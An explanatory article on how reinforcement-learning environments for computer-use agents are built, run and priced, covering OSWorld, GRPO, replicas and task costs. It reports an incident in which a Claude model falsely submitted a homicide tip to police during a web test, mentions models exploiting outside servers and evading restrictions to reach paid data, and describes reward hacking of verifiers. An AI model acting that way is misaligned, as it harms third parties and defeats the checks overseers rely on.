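# Building reinforcement learning environments for computer-use agents, and why it has been a bottleneck

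## What is a training environment for a computer-use agent?

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software through its graphical interface. It receives screenshots and responds with mouse and keyboard actions, so it can in principle use any program a person can, including business software that has no API. Typical tasks are filing an expense report, updating a customer record or building a table in a spreadsheet.

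Developers train these agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a program or a second AI model scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to better scores more likely. A training environment is the software in which the agent makes these attempts, together with the tools that start that software, reset it to a known state and observe it.

Environments and their tasks have been slow and expensive to make. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, call this work "a key bottleneck" for AI capabilities. In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) say the same of computer use, arguing that the learning algorithms are ready but lack environments and tasks to run on.

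### What the agent sees and does

The agent works in a loop. It receives the instruction and a screenshot and produces an action, the computer carries out the action, and the agent receives a new screenshot. In *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the field's standard test of such agents, a screenshot measures 1920 by 1080 pixels and an action is a line of Python code. For example, `click(300, 540)` clicks at that point on the screen, and `hotkey('ctrl', 'c')` copies. The agent can also wait, declare the task finished or declare it impossible. The loop ends when the agent makes either declaration or reaches the step limit, which was 15 in the first *OSWorld* experiments.

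Some agents also receive the accessibility tree, a text description of on-screen buttons, menus and fields that operating systems provide for assistive tools. It helps the agent find the right button. But not every program supports it well, and for a busy screen it can run to tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Xie and colleagues expected screenshots alone to prevail in the long run.

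Formally, the loop is a partially observable Markov decision process. The computer has a state, which is everything on its disk and in its memory. An action moves it from one state to another, and a reward function assigns a number to the result. The agent observes only the part of the state shown on the screen. For example, a spreadsheet can look finished on the screen while the file on the disk still holds the old version, because the agent never saved it.

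A complete attempt at a task is a rollout, and the record of its screenshots and actions is the trajectory.

### Imitation first, then practice

Training usually begins with imitation. Developers collect trajectories of successful work by people or a stronger model and train the agent to reproduce them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training a search agent, explains that for each example, training raises the probability of the next token the expert wrote. After a few thousand examples, the model has learned the form of the job. For a computer-use agent, according to *UI-Mate* (2026), that form includes writing valid commands, matching "the Save button" to a position on the screen, and choosing an action based on what came before. Reinforcement learning cannot easily start without this training, because a model that has never seen the command format will not invent it, and the scorer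 will have nothing to reward.

Imitation prepares an agent poorly for its own mistakes, because demonstrations mostly show competent work and contain few of the situations that mistakes lead to. If a bad click opens a dialog box that appears in no demonstration, the agent has no example to follow, and its next action is more likely to be bad too. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, identify these compounding errors as a weakness of imitation on long tasks. For example, an agent that gets 98% of its steps right and can never recover from a wrong one will finish a 50-step task about 36% of the time.

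If developers discard the failed demonstrations, a model trained on the successes may well beat its demonstrator's average, so *What Broke & Why* slightly overstates the limit when it adds that an imitator can at best become as good as its demonstrator. But the model still learns nothing from the failures or about routes the demonstrator never tried.

Reinforcement learning supplies some of what is missing, because the agent now acts for itself. It makes its own mistakes and is rewarded for rollouts in which it recovers from them. It also tries things no one showed it. Wang and colleagues first trained their agents on 3,578 successful trajectories from Claude Sonnet 4.6, then ran reinforcement learning on 10,858 tasks. During the second stage, the agents began issuing several actions at once, which shortened their trajectories by 33–45% at the same level of success. The reward measured only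 the outcome, so the agents found this shortcut themselves. *CUA-Master* (2026) also starts with imitation and adds reinforcement learning once imitation stops yielding gains.

### One task from start to finish

Wang and colleagues define a task as a triple (t, s, r), where t is an instruction in ordinary language, s is the starting state of the environment, and r is a reward function that scores the state the agent leaves behind with a number between 0 and 1. Usage varies; Barber and Denain, for example, count the starting state as part of the environment and use the terms "prompt" and "grader". The verifier is whatever computes the reward. When it tests the outcome against a definite standard, rather than predicting what human raters would like, researchers call the training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

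One spreadsheet task in OSWorld shows how the parts work together. A workbook has a column of names, some of them repeated. The instruction is to list each name once, in the original order, in a second column headed "Unique Names".

The environment resets before the rollout. OSWorld runs its software in a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) and restores that machine from a snapshot, a saved copy of its complete state. A set-up script then downloads the workbook and opens it in LibreOffice Calc, a free spreadsheet program. Every rollout has to begin from the same state, or differences in reward would partly reflect luck. For this reason, Scale AI's *Task Components*, a guide for people who write such tasks, recommends downloading fresh files each time rather than relying on what is already on the machine.

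The agent could type the names by hand, write a formula, or use the program's filter for removing duplicates. Suppose it opens the filter, ticks the wrong box, sees repeated names in the new column, undoes the change, and tries again before declaring the task finished.

A second script saves the file. Scale AI's guide requires this step because most applications do not save automatically, and the verifier would otherwise read an outdated copy. Next, a "getter" function copies the workbook out of the virtual machine, and an "evaluator" function compares it with a reference workbook prepared by the task's author. The reward is 1 if the two match and 0 if they do not. The wrong box does not lower the reward, and neither does choosing the filter over a formula, because an outcome reward depends only on the result.

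### OSWorld as the standard example

OSWorld contains 369 tasks of this kind on Ubuntu, a free operating system, and another 43 on Windows. They cover web browsing, e-mail, documents, spreadsheets, slides, image editing, media playback and programming, all in real applications. The agent has to use more than one application in 101 of them. Thirty are impossible, usually because the user asks for a function the program lacks, and the agent earns its reward on these by saying so.

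Each OSWorld task is a short text file with fields for the instruction, the set-up steps and the evaluator. In the documentation's example, the instruction is to save the current web page to the desktop as a PDF without margins. The set-up steps launch Chrome, connect it to the checking software and open the page. The evaluator field names the function to run, the place where the agent's PDF should be, and the source of the reference PDF, which the checking software makes from the same web address.

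The set-up steps matter because people tend to ask for help in the middle of something, with files open and half the work done, and Xie and colleagues wanted tasks to begin there. Their tasks have 302 different starting states. Storing a full snapshot for each would have taken gigabytes per task, so tasks share a snapshot and a script makes the changes each one needs.

The verifiers are even less uniform. To check a browser task, OSWorld may look for deleted cookies; for an e-mail task, it reads the mail program's profile files; for some tasks in the code editor VS Code, it calls an extension that Xie and colleagues wrote for this use. OSWorld needed 134 evaluator functions for 369 tasks, while WebArena, an earlier benchmark confined to websites, used 5 for 812 tasks. Covering such a range of software makes OSWorld realistic, but it also made the benchmark laborious to build, requiring roughly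 1,800 hours of student work.

OSWorld is a benchmark, but its tasks have the same parts as training tasks, and Xie and colleagues designed the system for learning as well as testing. It is becoming less useful as a benchmark. The best agent tested in their original paper, from April 2024, completed 12.24% of the tasks, compared with 72.36% for people, while Claude Opus 5 reaches 83.4%, according to *OSWorld-Pro* (2026). The tasks are also short, and Epoch AI puts their median length at six steps. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind OSWorld, has since released a corrected version and then OSWorld 2.0, whose 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI.

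### From rewards to learning

The usual method for turning a reward of 1 or 0 into a change in the model is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. GRPO runs the same task several times and compares each rollout's reward with the group's average.

Earlier practice relied on a second model, about as large as the agent, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that model. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the average reward over enough attempts at the same task is already an estimate of what to expect. Each rollout then gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

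Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

If 2 rollouts in a group of 8 succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the actions in the two successful rollouts more likely and those in the other six less likely, in proportion to these numbers. The values for other splits are as follows.

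| Successes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none present |

If all eight rollouts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero, the agent learns nothing from the task, and the computing time is wasted. Tasks therefore have to be hard for the agent, but not so hard that it almost never succeeds. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. Group size matters when pass rates are this low. With a pass rate of 2%, a group of 8 contains a success only about 15% of the time, and a group of 64 about 73% of the time.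 One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the agent passes it around 70% of the time, so an agent needs new tasks as it improves. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes replacing part of the task set between training runs for this reason, using each new model to find out what it still cannot do.

The table also shows that a rollout affects training more when its result is rare, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a side effect of dividing by the standard deviation. This helps when the rare result is a real success on a hard task, but it is a problem when the verifier has made a mistake. If all eight rollouts fail and the verifier wrongly passes one, that rollout gets +2.65.

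The signal is also coarse because every action in a successful rollout gets the same advantage. In the spreadsheet task, even the click on the wrong box gets +1.73. Useless clicks appear in failures at least as often as in successes, so their effects roughly cancel, but only over many rollouts.

Long rollouts cause a further difficulty. Developers normally collect a large batch of rollouts and update the model in several small steps. After the first step, the model is no longer quite the one that produced the rollouts. GRPO corrects for this token by token, weighting each by the ratio of its new probability to its old one and ignoring tokens whose ratio has moved too far. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that a ratio based on a single token is mostly noise, that the noise builds up with length, and that it can wreck a model beyond repair. Their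 alternative, GSPO, keeps the same advantage but computes one ratio for the whole response:

sᵢ = (new probability of response i / old probability of response i)^(1 / length)

GSPO then keeps or ignores each response as a unit, on the reasoning that the reward belongs to the whole response, so the correction should too. In experiments on mathematics and programming, GSPO ignored about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, yet models trained with it improved more for the same amount of computing. These results are only indirect evidence about computer use, but a computer-use trajectory is a long response, and Wang and colleagues chose GSPO for their agents for its stability.

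### Why mathematics and code are easier

None of this is specific to computer use. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had its first large successes in mathematics and programming, largely because most of the triple already existed there.

A mathematics problem needs an instruction and an answer. There is no software to start and nothing to reset. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the entire verifier in one line, as a reward of 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Questions with known answers are plentiful, and *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 of them for its reinforcement learning.

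Code takes more work, but programmers have already done much of it. A typical task, as Barber and Denain describe it, starts from a repository at a point in its history when some of its tests fail. The agent has to fix the fault, and the verifier runs the tests. The tests are imperfect, since a clumsy repair can pass as easily as a good one, but they do exist, and people who knew what the code was for wrote them.

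Whoever creates the spreadsheet task must write an instruction, prepare a workbook that fits it, and write a check that fits both, since LibreOffice does not come with a test for whether a column of names is free of duplicates. A mistake in any one of these parts spoils the others. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes a task that asks the agent to copy a picture into a document at the position of the cursor. The set-up script puts the cursor on the ninth line by pressing the down key eight times. If the word processor is still loading when the script runs, the cursor ends up somewhere else, and when the agent puts the picture there, as the user asked, the check marks the position as wrong.

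Wang and colleagues guard against some of these mismatches by preparing a "golden" state for each task, in which the work is complete, and requiring the reward function to distinguish it from the starting state. This is a sensible minimum test because it catches reward functions that always pass or always fail, but it doesn't show whether they correctly judge the many other states in which an agent has done half the job or done it wrongly.

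Barber and Denain note that a single spreadsheet environment might support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often contains just one. This gives computer use one advantage over code, because many tasks can share the same expensive software. Each task still needs its own instruction, starting files and check.

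## Why can agents not simply practise on live websites and ordinary software?

Agents can learn some tasks by practising on live websites and ordinary software. Researchers at Microsoft and two universities have trained an agent on live websites with good results. But this approach works badly for much of what people would hand to an agent, such as sending messages, placing orders and editing records. Reinforcement learning needs an environment that returns to the same starting state, runs in many copies at once, lets the verifier read what happened and prevents the agent's mistakes from doing harm.

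### What training requires

*A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL*, from Amazon's AGI Lab, gives an example of a good training task: buy the cheapest blue cotton shirt available in size M. Suppose an agent training with GRPO attempts this task eight times on a real shop's website and buys the last such shirt in the first rollout. In the other seven, a different shirt will be the cheapest, and a check written for the original one will fail them. Training will then strengthen everything the agent did in the first rollout and weaken what it did in the rest, although the only difference was the stock. Resetting the site before each rollout prevents this by restoring the stock.

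Rollouts also have to run at the same time, because a hard task needs dozens of them and running them one after another would take far too long. But if they share one account, one rollout can empty the basket that another is filling. Each needs its own copy of the shopping site, or at least its own isolated session.

The verifier also needs access to the shop's database, which records the shirt, size and delivery address of every order. Only the shop can read that database. An outsider sees the confirmation page, which may omit the detail the agent got wrong.

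The orders an agent places during training must also not be real, because reinforcement learning works by trying actions, including bad ones. Amazon's AGI Lab warns that an untrained agent will click random buttons, delete data or buy items costing $5,000.

AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), gives a shorter list: an environment must be resettable, efficient enough for many attempts, and "rewardable". His list omits harm, perhaps because a model practising mathematics is unlikely to cause any.

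### Where live sites and ordinary software fall short

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), asks why agents have improved more slowly at computer use than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether an Etsy order went through. Part of his answer is that a domain has to be "grindable" as well as verifiable. Models learn so little from each attempt that developers must be able to run many attempts in parallel against a deterministic simulator that they can replay. Developers can do this for coding by giving a thousand agents identical containers with the same repository, but if they sent a thousand bots to Amazon's checkout, Amazon would detect and block them.

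Patel also names other causes, including a shortage of good visual data in the models' earlier training. He expects clones of common applications to solve the problem for computer use, though he calls them labour-intensive to build. He sees no such solution for skills like running a business or winning court cases, where the outcome depends on the outside world and may take years.

Someone training an agent on a live website cannot readily copy the site or verify the agent's results. A customer can easily tell whether an order went through, but someone training an agent on Etsy's site cannot look in Etsy's records, and a thousand rollouts would leave a thousand orders to check. A simulator that can be copied usually also allows results to be verified, because whoever controls it can read its state.

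Wang and colleagues rule out real websites for training because of logins, rate limits and state that developers cannot set, inspect or reset. A thousand isolated rollouts on a site that requires a login would need a thousand accounts. Rate limits cap how many requests a visitor can make in a given time, and hundreds of rollouts from one data centre soon reach that cap. Sites also change. Amazon's AGI Lab points out that if a shop redesigns its pages overnight, a trajectory that was correct yesterday can become a misleading example.

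Desktop software is easier to control because developers can copy the whole computer it runs on. But commercial programs usually need a licence for each copy, which is one reason to train on free programs such as LibreOffice, even if most office workers use something else. Many programs also keep their data on the vendor's servers, so restoring the computer from a saved copy brings back the old files but does not undo actions such as sending an e-mail or making a booking.

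Instructions to behave safely are not a reliable substitute for a closed environment. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) reports on things Claude models did on real websites. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the best-known case, which happened in an automated test, not in training. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive, but not submitting forms. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a police tip form. The model used the form to report seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

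The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. Bonifacic (2026), in *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*, also found no sign that it had diverted police resources. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's report also describes models exploiting software flaws on outside servers and getting around restrictions to reach paid data. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

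Practice on the open web would involve something close to inventing tasks on arbitrary pages and attempting them. Haiku 4.5 was a finished model, whereas a training run would make many thousands of attempts with an unfinished one. If the verifier happened to reward the agent for submitting a form, training would make it more likely to submit the next form it encountered.

### Two early attempts

In December 2016, OpenAI released Universe, a platform that let agents practise on more than a thousand existing games, websites and other programs. The agent received the pixels of a remote desktop and sent back keystrokes and mouse movements, so nobody had to modify the programs. But the programs ran in real time and did not wait for the agent, so it could not practise faster than real time. Universe also had to read scores off the screen, and this often went wrong. OpenAI later replaced it with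 a library built on game emulators, which can save and reload a game at any point.

*World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) had agents use a keyboard and mouse, but not on the live web. Its best-known part, MiniWoB, is a set of about a hundred miniature web pages, each 160 by 210 pixels, with tasks such as clicking a named button or picking a date. The pages reset instantly and compute their own rewards, but they look little like real websites. For more realism, the researchers also recorded the traffic between a browser and real sites and replayed it offline. A recording contains responses only to requests made during the recording, so an agent that tries something new may get no response.

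Researchers at Apple have since returned to recorded traffic in *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), which stores and replays web traffic so that pages look the same on every visit but remain interactive. They also had a language model write environments, and trained an agent by reinforcement learning on thousands of environments from both methods. Replay works better for browsing than for buying, because an order changes what the shop's server should send next, and generating that response requires software that does the server's job.

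### Snapshots, self-hosting and replicas

For programs that keep everything on one computer, a virtual machine restored from a snapshot is enough, as in OSWorld. But each machine needs a disk of about 24 GB, so many copies take up a lot of space. *OSGym* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses copy-on-write, in which all the machines read from one shared disk and each stores only the blocks it changes. For 128 machines, this cut the space from 3.1 terabytes to 366 gigabytes, and the time to prepare each disk from 30 seconds to 0.8. *OSGym* also starts all its machines before training and resets each one after use, because creating new ones during training is slow and prone to failure.

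A snapshot of the agent's computer does not include a website's data, which sits on a server elsewhere. If the site's software is open source, developers can run the server themselves. The benchmark WebArena does this with a shop, a forum and a code-hosting site, among others. Developers can then read the server's database and restore it between rollouts, though simultaneous rollouts that change data need separate copies. They cannot host Gmail or Slack this way because the code is not public.

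The remaining option is a replica, an imitation of the real application that the developer controls completely. Wang and colleagues use 94 replicas and had AI models write the code, because building them by hand is expensive. Each replica runs in a browser and has an interface that lets a program set, read and reset its state.

Setting the state is called state injection. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a mail application. Depending on the starting data, the inbox is empty, contains unanswered threads about a project deadline, or holds a large backlog of messages. Changing the data creates new tasks without changing the code or layout, so the agent can practise writing a first message, finding out who has not yet confirmed a date, or clearing the backlog.

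With session isolation, the replica ties every change, upload and reset to one session, so hundreds of rollouts can use the same running application without one rollout's changes appearing in another. If one rollout deletes a message, the message remains in the others.

Replicas also make verification easier. After a rollout, a program can compare the final state with the initial one and list the differences. If the task was to reply to one message and archive another, the list should show only one new sent message and one archived message. If the agent also deleted a contact, the list would show that too, whereas a confirmation page on a live site probably would not.

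This control is of little use if the replica differs too much from the original. Amazon's AGI Lab warns against replicas in which some buttons do nothing when clicked. An agent trained on such a replica learns only the route the developer intended and fails when a real site behaves less predictably. The lab also wants replicas to have many records and varied layouts, because agents easily overfit to a small set of either.

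### Running a thousand computers

In the training run described in *ComputerRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), each rollout had its own Ubuntu virtual machine with two virtual processor cores and 4 GB of memory. These machines ran on seven servers, each of which can reliably host 200. The system ran 1,024 rollouts at once, while a separate cluster of 128 GPUs ran and trained the model. The reinforcement learning took 58 hours. Wang and colleagues used about 2,000 machines in parallel.

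A server that can run 240 threads can host 200 machines with two cores each, or 400 cores in total, because the machines are rarely all busy at the same moment. Memory is harder to share, and at 4 GB each the machines take 800 GB of the roughly 950 GB available.

Qin and colleagues measured the same effect. The processor is the limit when a server runs only a few machines, but as more are added the limit becomes memory, which is much cheaper. They estimate that running 128 machines costs about $300 a day on 128 small servers and about $30 a day on two large servers. On the cheapest hardware they priced, a machine costs $0.23 a day, so a thousand would cost less than $250 a day.

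Developers run many machines in parallel to save time. In a trial run, Qin and colleagues collected 2,863 rollouts with 42,835 steps, which they estimated would have taken 115,654 seconds without parallel machines. That is about 2.7 seconds per step, or 40 seconds for an average rollout of 15 steps. At that rate, eight rollouts of each of Wang and colleagues' 10,858 training tasks would take one machine about 40 days. A group of 1,024 machines would need about an hour, provided the GPUs could generate actions fast enough.

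Agents often cannot practise this way, partly because it is slow. *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) ran 256 browsers with 24 GPUs and completed 23,760 steps in about half an hour. That is one step per browser every 19 seconds, much of it spent waiting for the model. A simple system makes the waiting worse by advancing all browsers together, so the browsers and GPUs all wait for the slowest page to load. *WebGym* instead lets each browser proceed as soon as its next action is ready. With 64 processors, this cut the time for 1,800 rollouts from 264 minutes to 49.

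Keeping the machines running is harder than paying for them. Lai and colleagues found that OSWorld's virtual machines froze under heavy load and lost their network connections, and that the constant screenshots could saturate the network. Qin and colleagues had to raise several of Linux's default limits because 128 machines on one server reached those limits and failed without an error message. Their system retries a failed action up to ten times, then moves the task to another machine.

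These faults affect learning as well as speed. If a machine crashes during a good rollout and the system records a failure, training discourages what the agent did right. Amazon's AGI Lab therefore asks developers to decide when a rollout counts as failed and when it counts as invalid.

Virtual machines do not solve the problem of live websites either, because the browser inside them can still connect to the internet. Lai and colleagues routed their traffic through a pool of proxy addresses to make online services less likely to block it.

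### WebGym: training on live websites anyway

Bai and colleagues use the live web despite its drawbacks because of its variety. Their training set has 292,092 tasks on 127,645 websites, far more sites than any collection of replicas. Typical tasks are to find a product code in a manufacturer's catalogue or the date of the next Baden Marathon.

The task set draws on ten existing collections. For each task, GPT-4o wrote a rubric that lists the facts a correct answer must establish, sorted into groups. A task's difficulty is the number of facts in its rubric. GPT-4o then made easier tasks by dropping groups of facts from harder ones. One task asks for an upcoming piano concert by a prize winner of the Chopin Competition, with details of the pianist and the event. Its rubric has nine facts in three groups, and the task yields five smaller ones, such as finding only the details of the pianist.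 If the full task is well defined, so are the smaller ones, and the agent succeeds at them more often.

Because outsiders cannot read a website's database, GPT-4o also judges whether the agent succeeded. It selects the informative screenshots from a rollout, checks each criterion in the task's rubric against them and the agent's final answer, and gives a reward of 1 only if every criterion holds. If a task has a reference answer, that overrides the judge, but most tasks have none. Bai and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human ones on 80 trajectories. The rubrics made the judge more accurate and reduced false positives, but increased false negatives because some rubrics are too strict.

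The learning method is simpler than GRPO. It raises the probability of the actions in successful rollouts and ignores the failures, so the agent learns nothing from what went wrong. Bai and colleagues chose it because it is stable and allows quick experiments, but it also suits live websites. GRPO compares several rollouts of one task, which must all start from the same state. The simpler method makes no such comparison, so it can work with a single attempt at each task, and most of WebGym's training was on tasks the agent had not seen before.

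The agent, an 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3-VL, improved from 26.2% to 42.9% on 1,167 test tasks, each from a different website that was absent from training. GPT-4o reached 27.1% on the same tasks, and GPT-5 reached 29.8% on a sample of 300. The comparison with these two models is less informative than the agent's own improvement, because both are older general-purpose models and worked from screenshots with numbered labels. The trained agent's score may also be somewhat inflated, if it has learned to write answers that the judge, GPT-4o, accepts.

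A variety of subjects did help. When Bai and colleagues removed half of the subject areas from the training set, the best result fell from 34.5% to 31.0%, although plenty of unused tasks remained. Limiting the agent to fewer steps per rollout helped more, raising the best result from 38.2% to 42.9%. Such limits are possible because even the hard tasks take only about 12 steps on average.

WebGym works largely because most of its tasks involve looking things up. Reading a page doesn't change the site, so nothing needs to be reset, and a mistake usually only wastes time. The same approach would not teach an agent to process refunds or edit customer records, where each rollout would alter real data behind a login.

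Websites can block agents even when they are only reading pages. The supplement to *WebGym* shows that sites blocked the agent more and more often as training went on. The system uses GPT-4o to detect blocks and stops visiting those sites, so the training set gradually shrinks towards sites that don't block bots. About half of the tasks are on 20 websites, and a block by any one of them removes thousands of tasks.

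## What does it take to build an environment by hand, and what does it cost?

A simple replica of a website costs about $20,000, and each task for it costs between $200 and $2,000. One replica can support hundreds of tasks, so the tasks usually cost more than the replica, and training on them can cost even more. Most of the cost of building is skilled labour. People have to copy the program, invent files and messages for a believable user, write the tasks and their checks, and then test one another's work.

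### Copying the software and filling it with data

Builders first choose software that people use for valuable work and that produces checkable results. One founder told Barber and Denain that "enterprise workflows", such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, suit laboratories for both reasons. If the software is free, builders can install it in a virtual machine. Otherwise they usually need a replica. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026), who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describe suppliers that hire overseas developers to reproduce the interfaces of sites such as DoorDash and Uber Eats. Much of this work, they write, is rote software engineering, slow enough that laboratories prefer to outsource it.

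The resulting environments are often poor. A researcher at one laboratory complained to Barber and Denain that people "vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful", meaning they let an AI model write the code and barely check it. If a replica's date filter doesn't work, for instance, every task that depends on it is impossible.

Amazon's AGI Lab asks for realistic, explorable replicas with varied data, as well as correct verifiers and stable infrastructure. Time-outs and incomplete resets make training less stable, and they are easy to overlook when judging a replica by its looks.

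Next, builders fill the software with data. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) includes a task in which the agent claims back a work expense. The agent must find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through an e-mail account and a bank account, and recover the employee's details from an earlier report. The builder has to make the amounts, dates and order numbers agree across all these sources, except for one inconsistency that the agent should notice and ask about.

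Some suppliers start from real records instead. Scale AI's product page *RL Environments* offers an environment made from the anonymised history of a mobile games studio with 51 employees, though agents work in it through software tools, not a screen. In October 2026 the training firm micro1 said it would spend $1 billion on company data to build practice environments (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

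### Writing, solving and repairing tasks

Realistic tasks are hard to find because companies rarely publish complete workflows, which contain private data and depend on in-house software. The *OSWorld 2.0* team interviewed practitioners, which produced good ideas but was expensive. Questionnaires were quick to send out but yielded few usable tasks, because respondents misjudged how complex a task should be and seldom answered follow-up questions. In the end, a small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks. They learned each field from tutorials, documentation and the software itself, and also prepared the files, set up the environments and wrote the checks.

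Building a task by hand takes hours. Students spent 1,800 hours on the original OSWorld, or about five hours per task. For *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark for testing model judges, annotators spent 4 hours designing each task and recording themselves doing it, and reviewers spent another 1.7. *OSWorld-Pro* reports 5 to 20 hours of annotation per task, depending on the number of steps. These figures cover somewhat different work but are of the same order of magnitude. For *WebHarbor* (2026), 57 contributors took about five months to build 153 website environments and 3,518 tasks.

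Someone other than the author then solves the task using only the instruction and the starting environment. This shows whether the task is possible and whether someone else understands the instruction as the author intended. Two people did this for every task in *OSWorld 2.0*, where the median task takes 1.6 hours, so two solutions take more than three hours. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in Google's office software, estimates three hours for a single solution, or $45 at $15 an hour. At $100 an hour, which is closer to specialists' pay for this work, the same solution costs $300.

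Even a task that people can solve may have a faulty check. The *OSWorld 2.0* team ran several leading agents on each task because agents find solutions that the task's author did not foresee. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the check covers only the places along the way, an agent can pass with a driving route. When annotators find such a flaw, they tighten the check, reword the instruction or drop the task. Earning reward without doing the task is called reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees put resistance to it first among their criteria for quality, and one founder said that achieving it takes "many many iterations".

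Reviewers often discard finished work. In *AgentHorizon*, they rejected 327 of 850 recordings (38%) that professional annotators had made and that were supposed to show successful attempts. Even heavily checked tasks can be bad. OpenAI examined 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks that people had screened for quality, found serious problems in 59.4% of them and stopped using the benchmark, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the Chinese market for training data.

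Barber and Denain conclude that maintaining quality while making more tasks is the industry's main operational limit. One founder told them that experts are fairly easy to find, but that managing them and checking their work is hard. Another interviewee asked how a supplier can be sure that its contractors aren't simply using language models. Longer tasks make checking harder, because a reviewer has to follow hundreds of steps to find one mistake. *OSWorld-Pro* reports that its reviewers were good at pointing out particular faults but couldn't give comprehensive feedback on work that had taken an annotator up to 20 hours.

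### Setting the difficulty

A finished task must also be the right difficulty for the agent that will train on it, since the agent learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail or all succeed. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) write in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* that the only way to calibrate difficulty is to have the model attempt the task many times and adjust the task based on the results. If the agent's pass rate is p, the chance of at least one success in n rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

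| Pass rate | At least one success in 64 rollouts | At least one success in 128 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 27% | 47% |
| 1% | 47% | 72% |
| 2% | 73% | 92% |
| 3% | 86% | 98% |
| 5% | 96% | 99.9% |

These numbers help explain why interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%. If a model fails a task 64 times in a row, the task may be impossible, but a model with a 2% pass rate on a sound task also has a 27% chance of failing that many times in a row. One founder therefore accepts a pass rate of zero only if another person has solved the task blind.

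The training system at Amazon's AGI Lab tracks the agent's recent success on each task and favours tasks with a pass rate of roughly 30–70%. This wastes little computing, because a group of eight rollouts contains both successes and failures 94% of the time at a pass rate of 30% or 70%, compared with 15% of the time at a pass rate of 2%.

A buyer can use the 2% minimum to decide whether a task is worth having at all, while Amazon uses its range to choose which tasks to practise now. Tasks that the agent almost never solves now can become useful later, so one of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a mixture of tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%.

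Amazon's recipe also includes training that needs no new environments. The lab found that extra training on mathematics and programming problems, with no web tasks, improved an agent's results on the lab's internal web tests. It attributes this to better planning. For example, an agent looking for customer reviews works out which menu should contain them instead of scrolling until it gives up. Still, the lab calls data a major bottleneck and considers task design more important than the number of tasks.

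Tasks lose their value as models improve. Jerry Wu, chief executive of Halluminate, which builds environments for financial work, estimates that tasks must double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful to the best models (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). Replicas last longer, and Kourabi and Patel describe them as one-time purchases that laboratories reuse for later models.

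Trying to make tasks harder can also make them less realistic. Kan and colleagues cite a task in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, that asks for a travel itinerary and gives more than a thousand words of instructions. In real life, the hard part would be gathering those details from e-mails, messages and websites. They would rather build tasks from screen recordings of people at work, which also show the final state that a verifier should check for.

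### What laboratories pay

The best public information on prices comes from Barber and Denain's 18 interviews, published in early 2026. They spoke to nine people and received written answers from the other nine. Some of their best-known figures are second-hand.

| Item | Price | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Simple website replica | About $20,000 | Second-hand, from Kourabi and Patel |
| Faithful replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One interviewee |
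| One task | $200–$2,000 | Several interviewees |
| One exceptionally complex programming task | Up to $20,000, rarely | Interviewees |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the ordinary price | Two founders, independently |
| Computing to train on one task | About $2,400 | Second-hand, from the supplier Mechanize |

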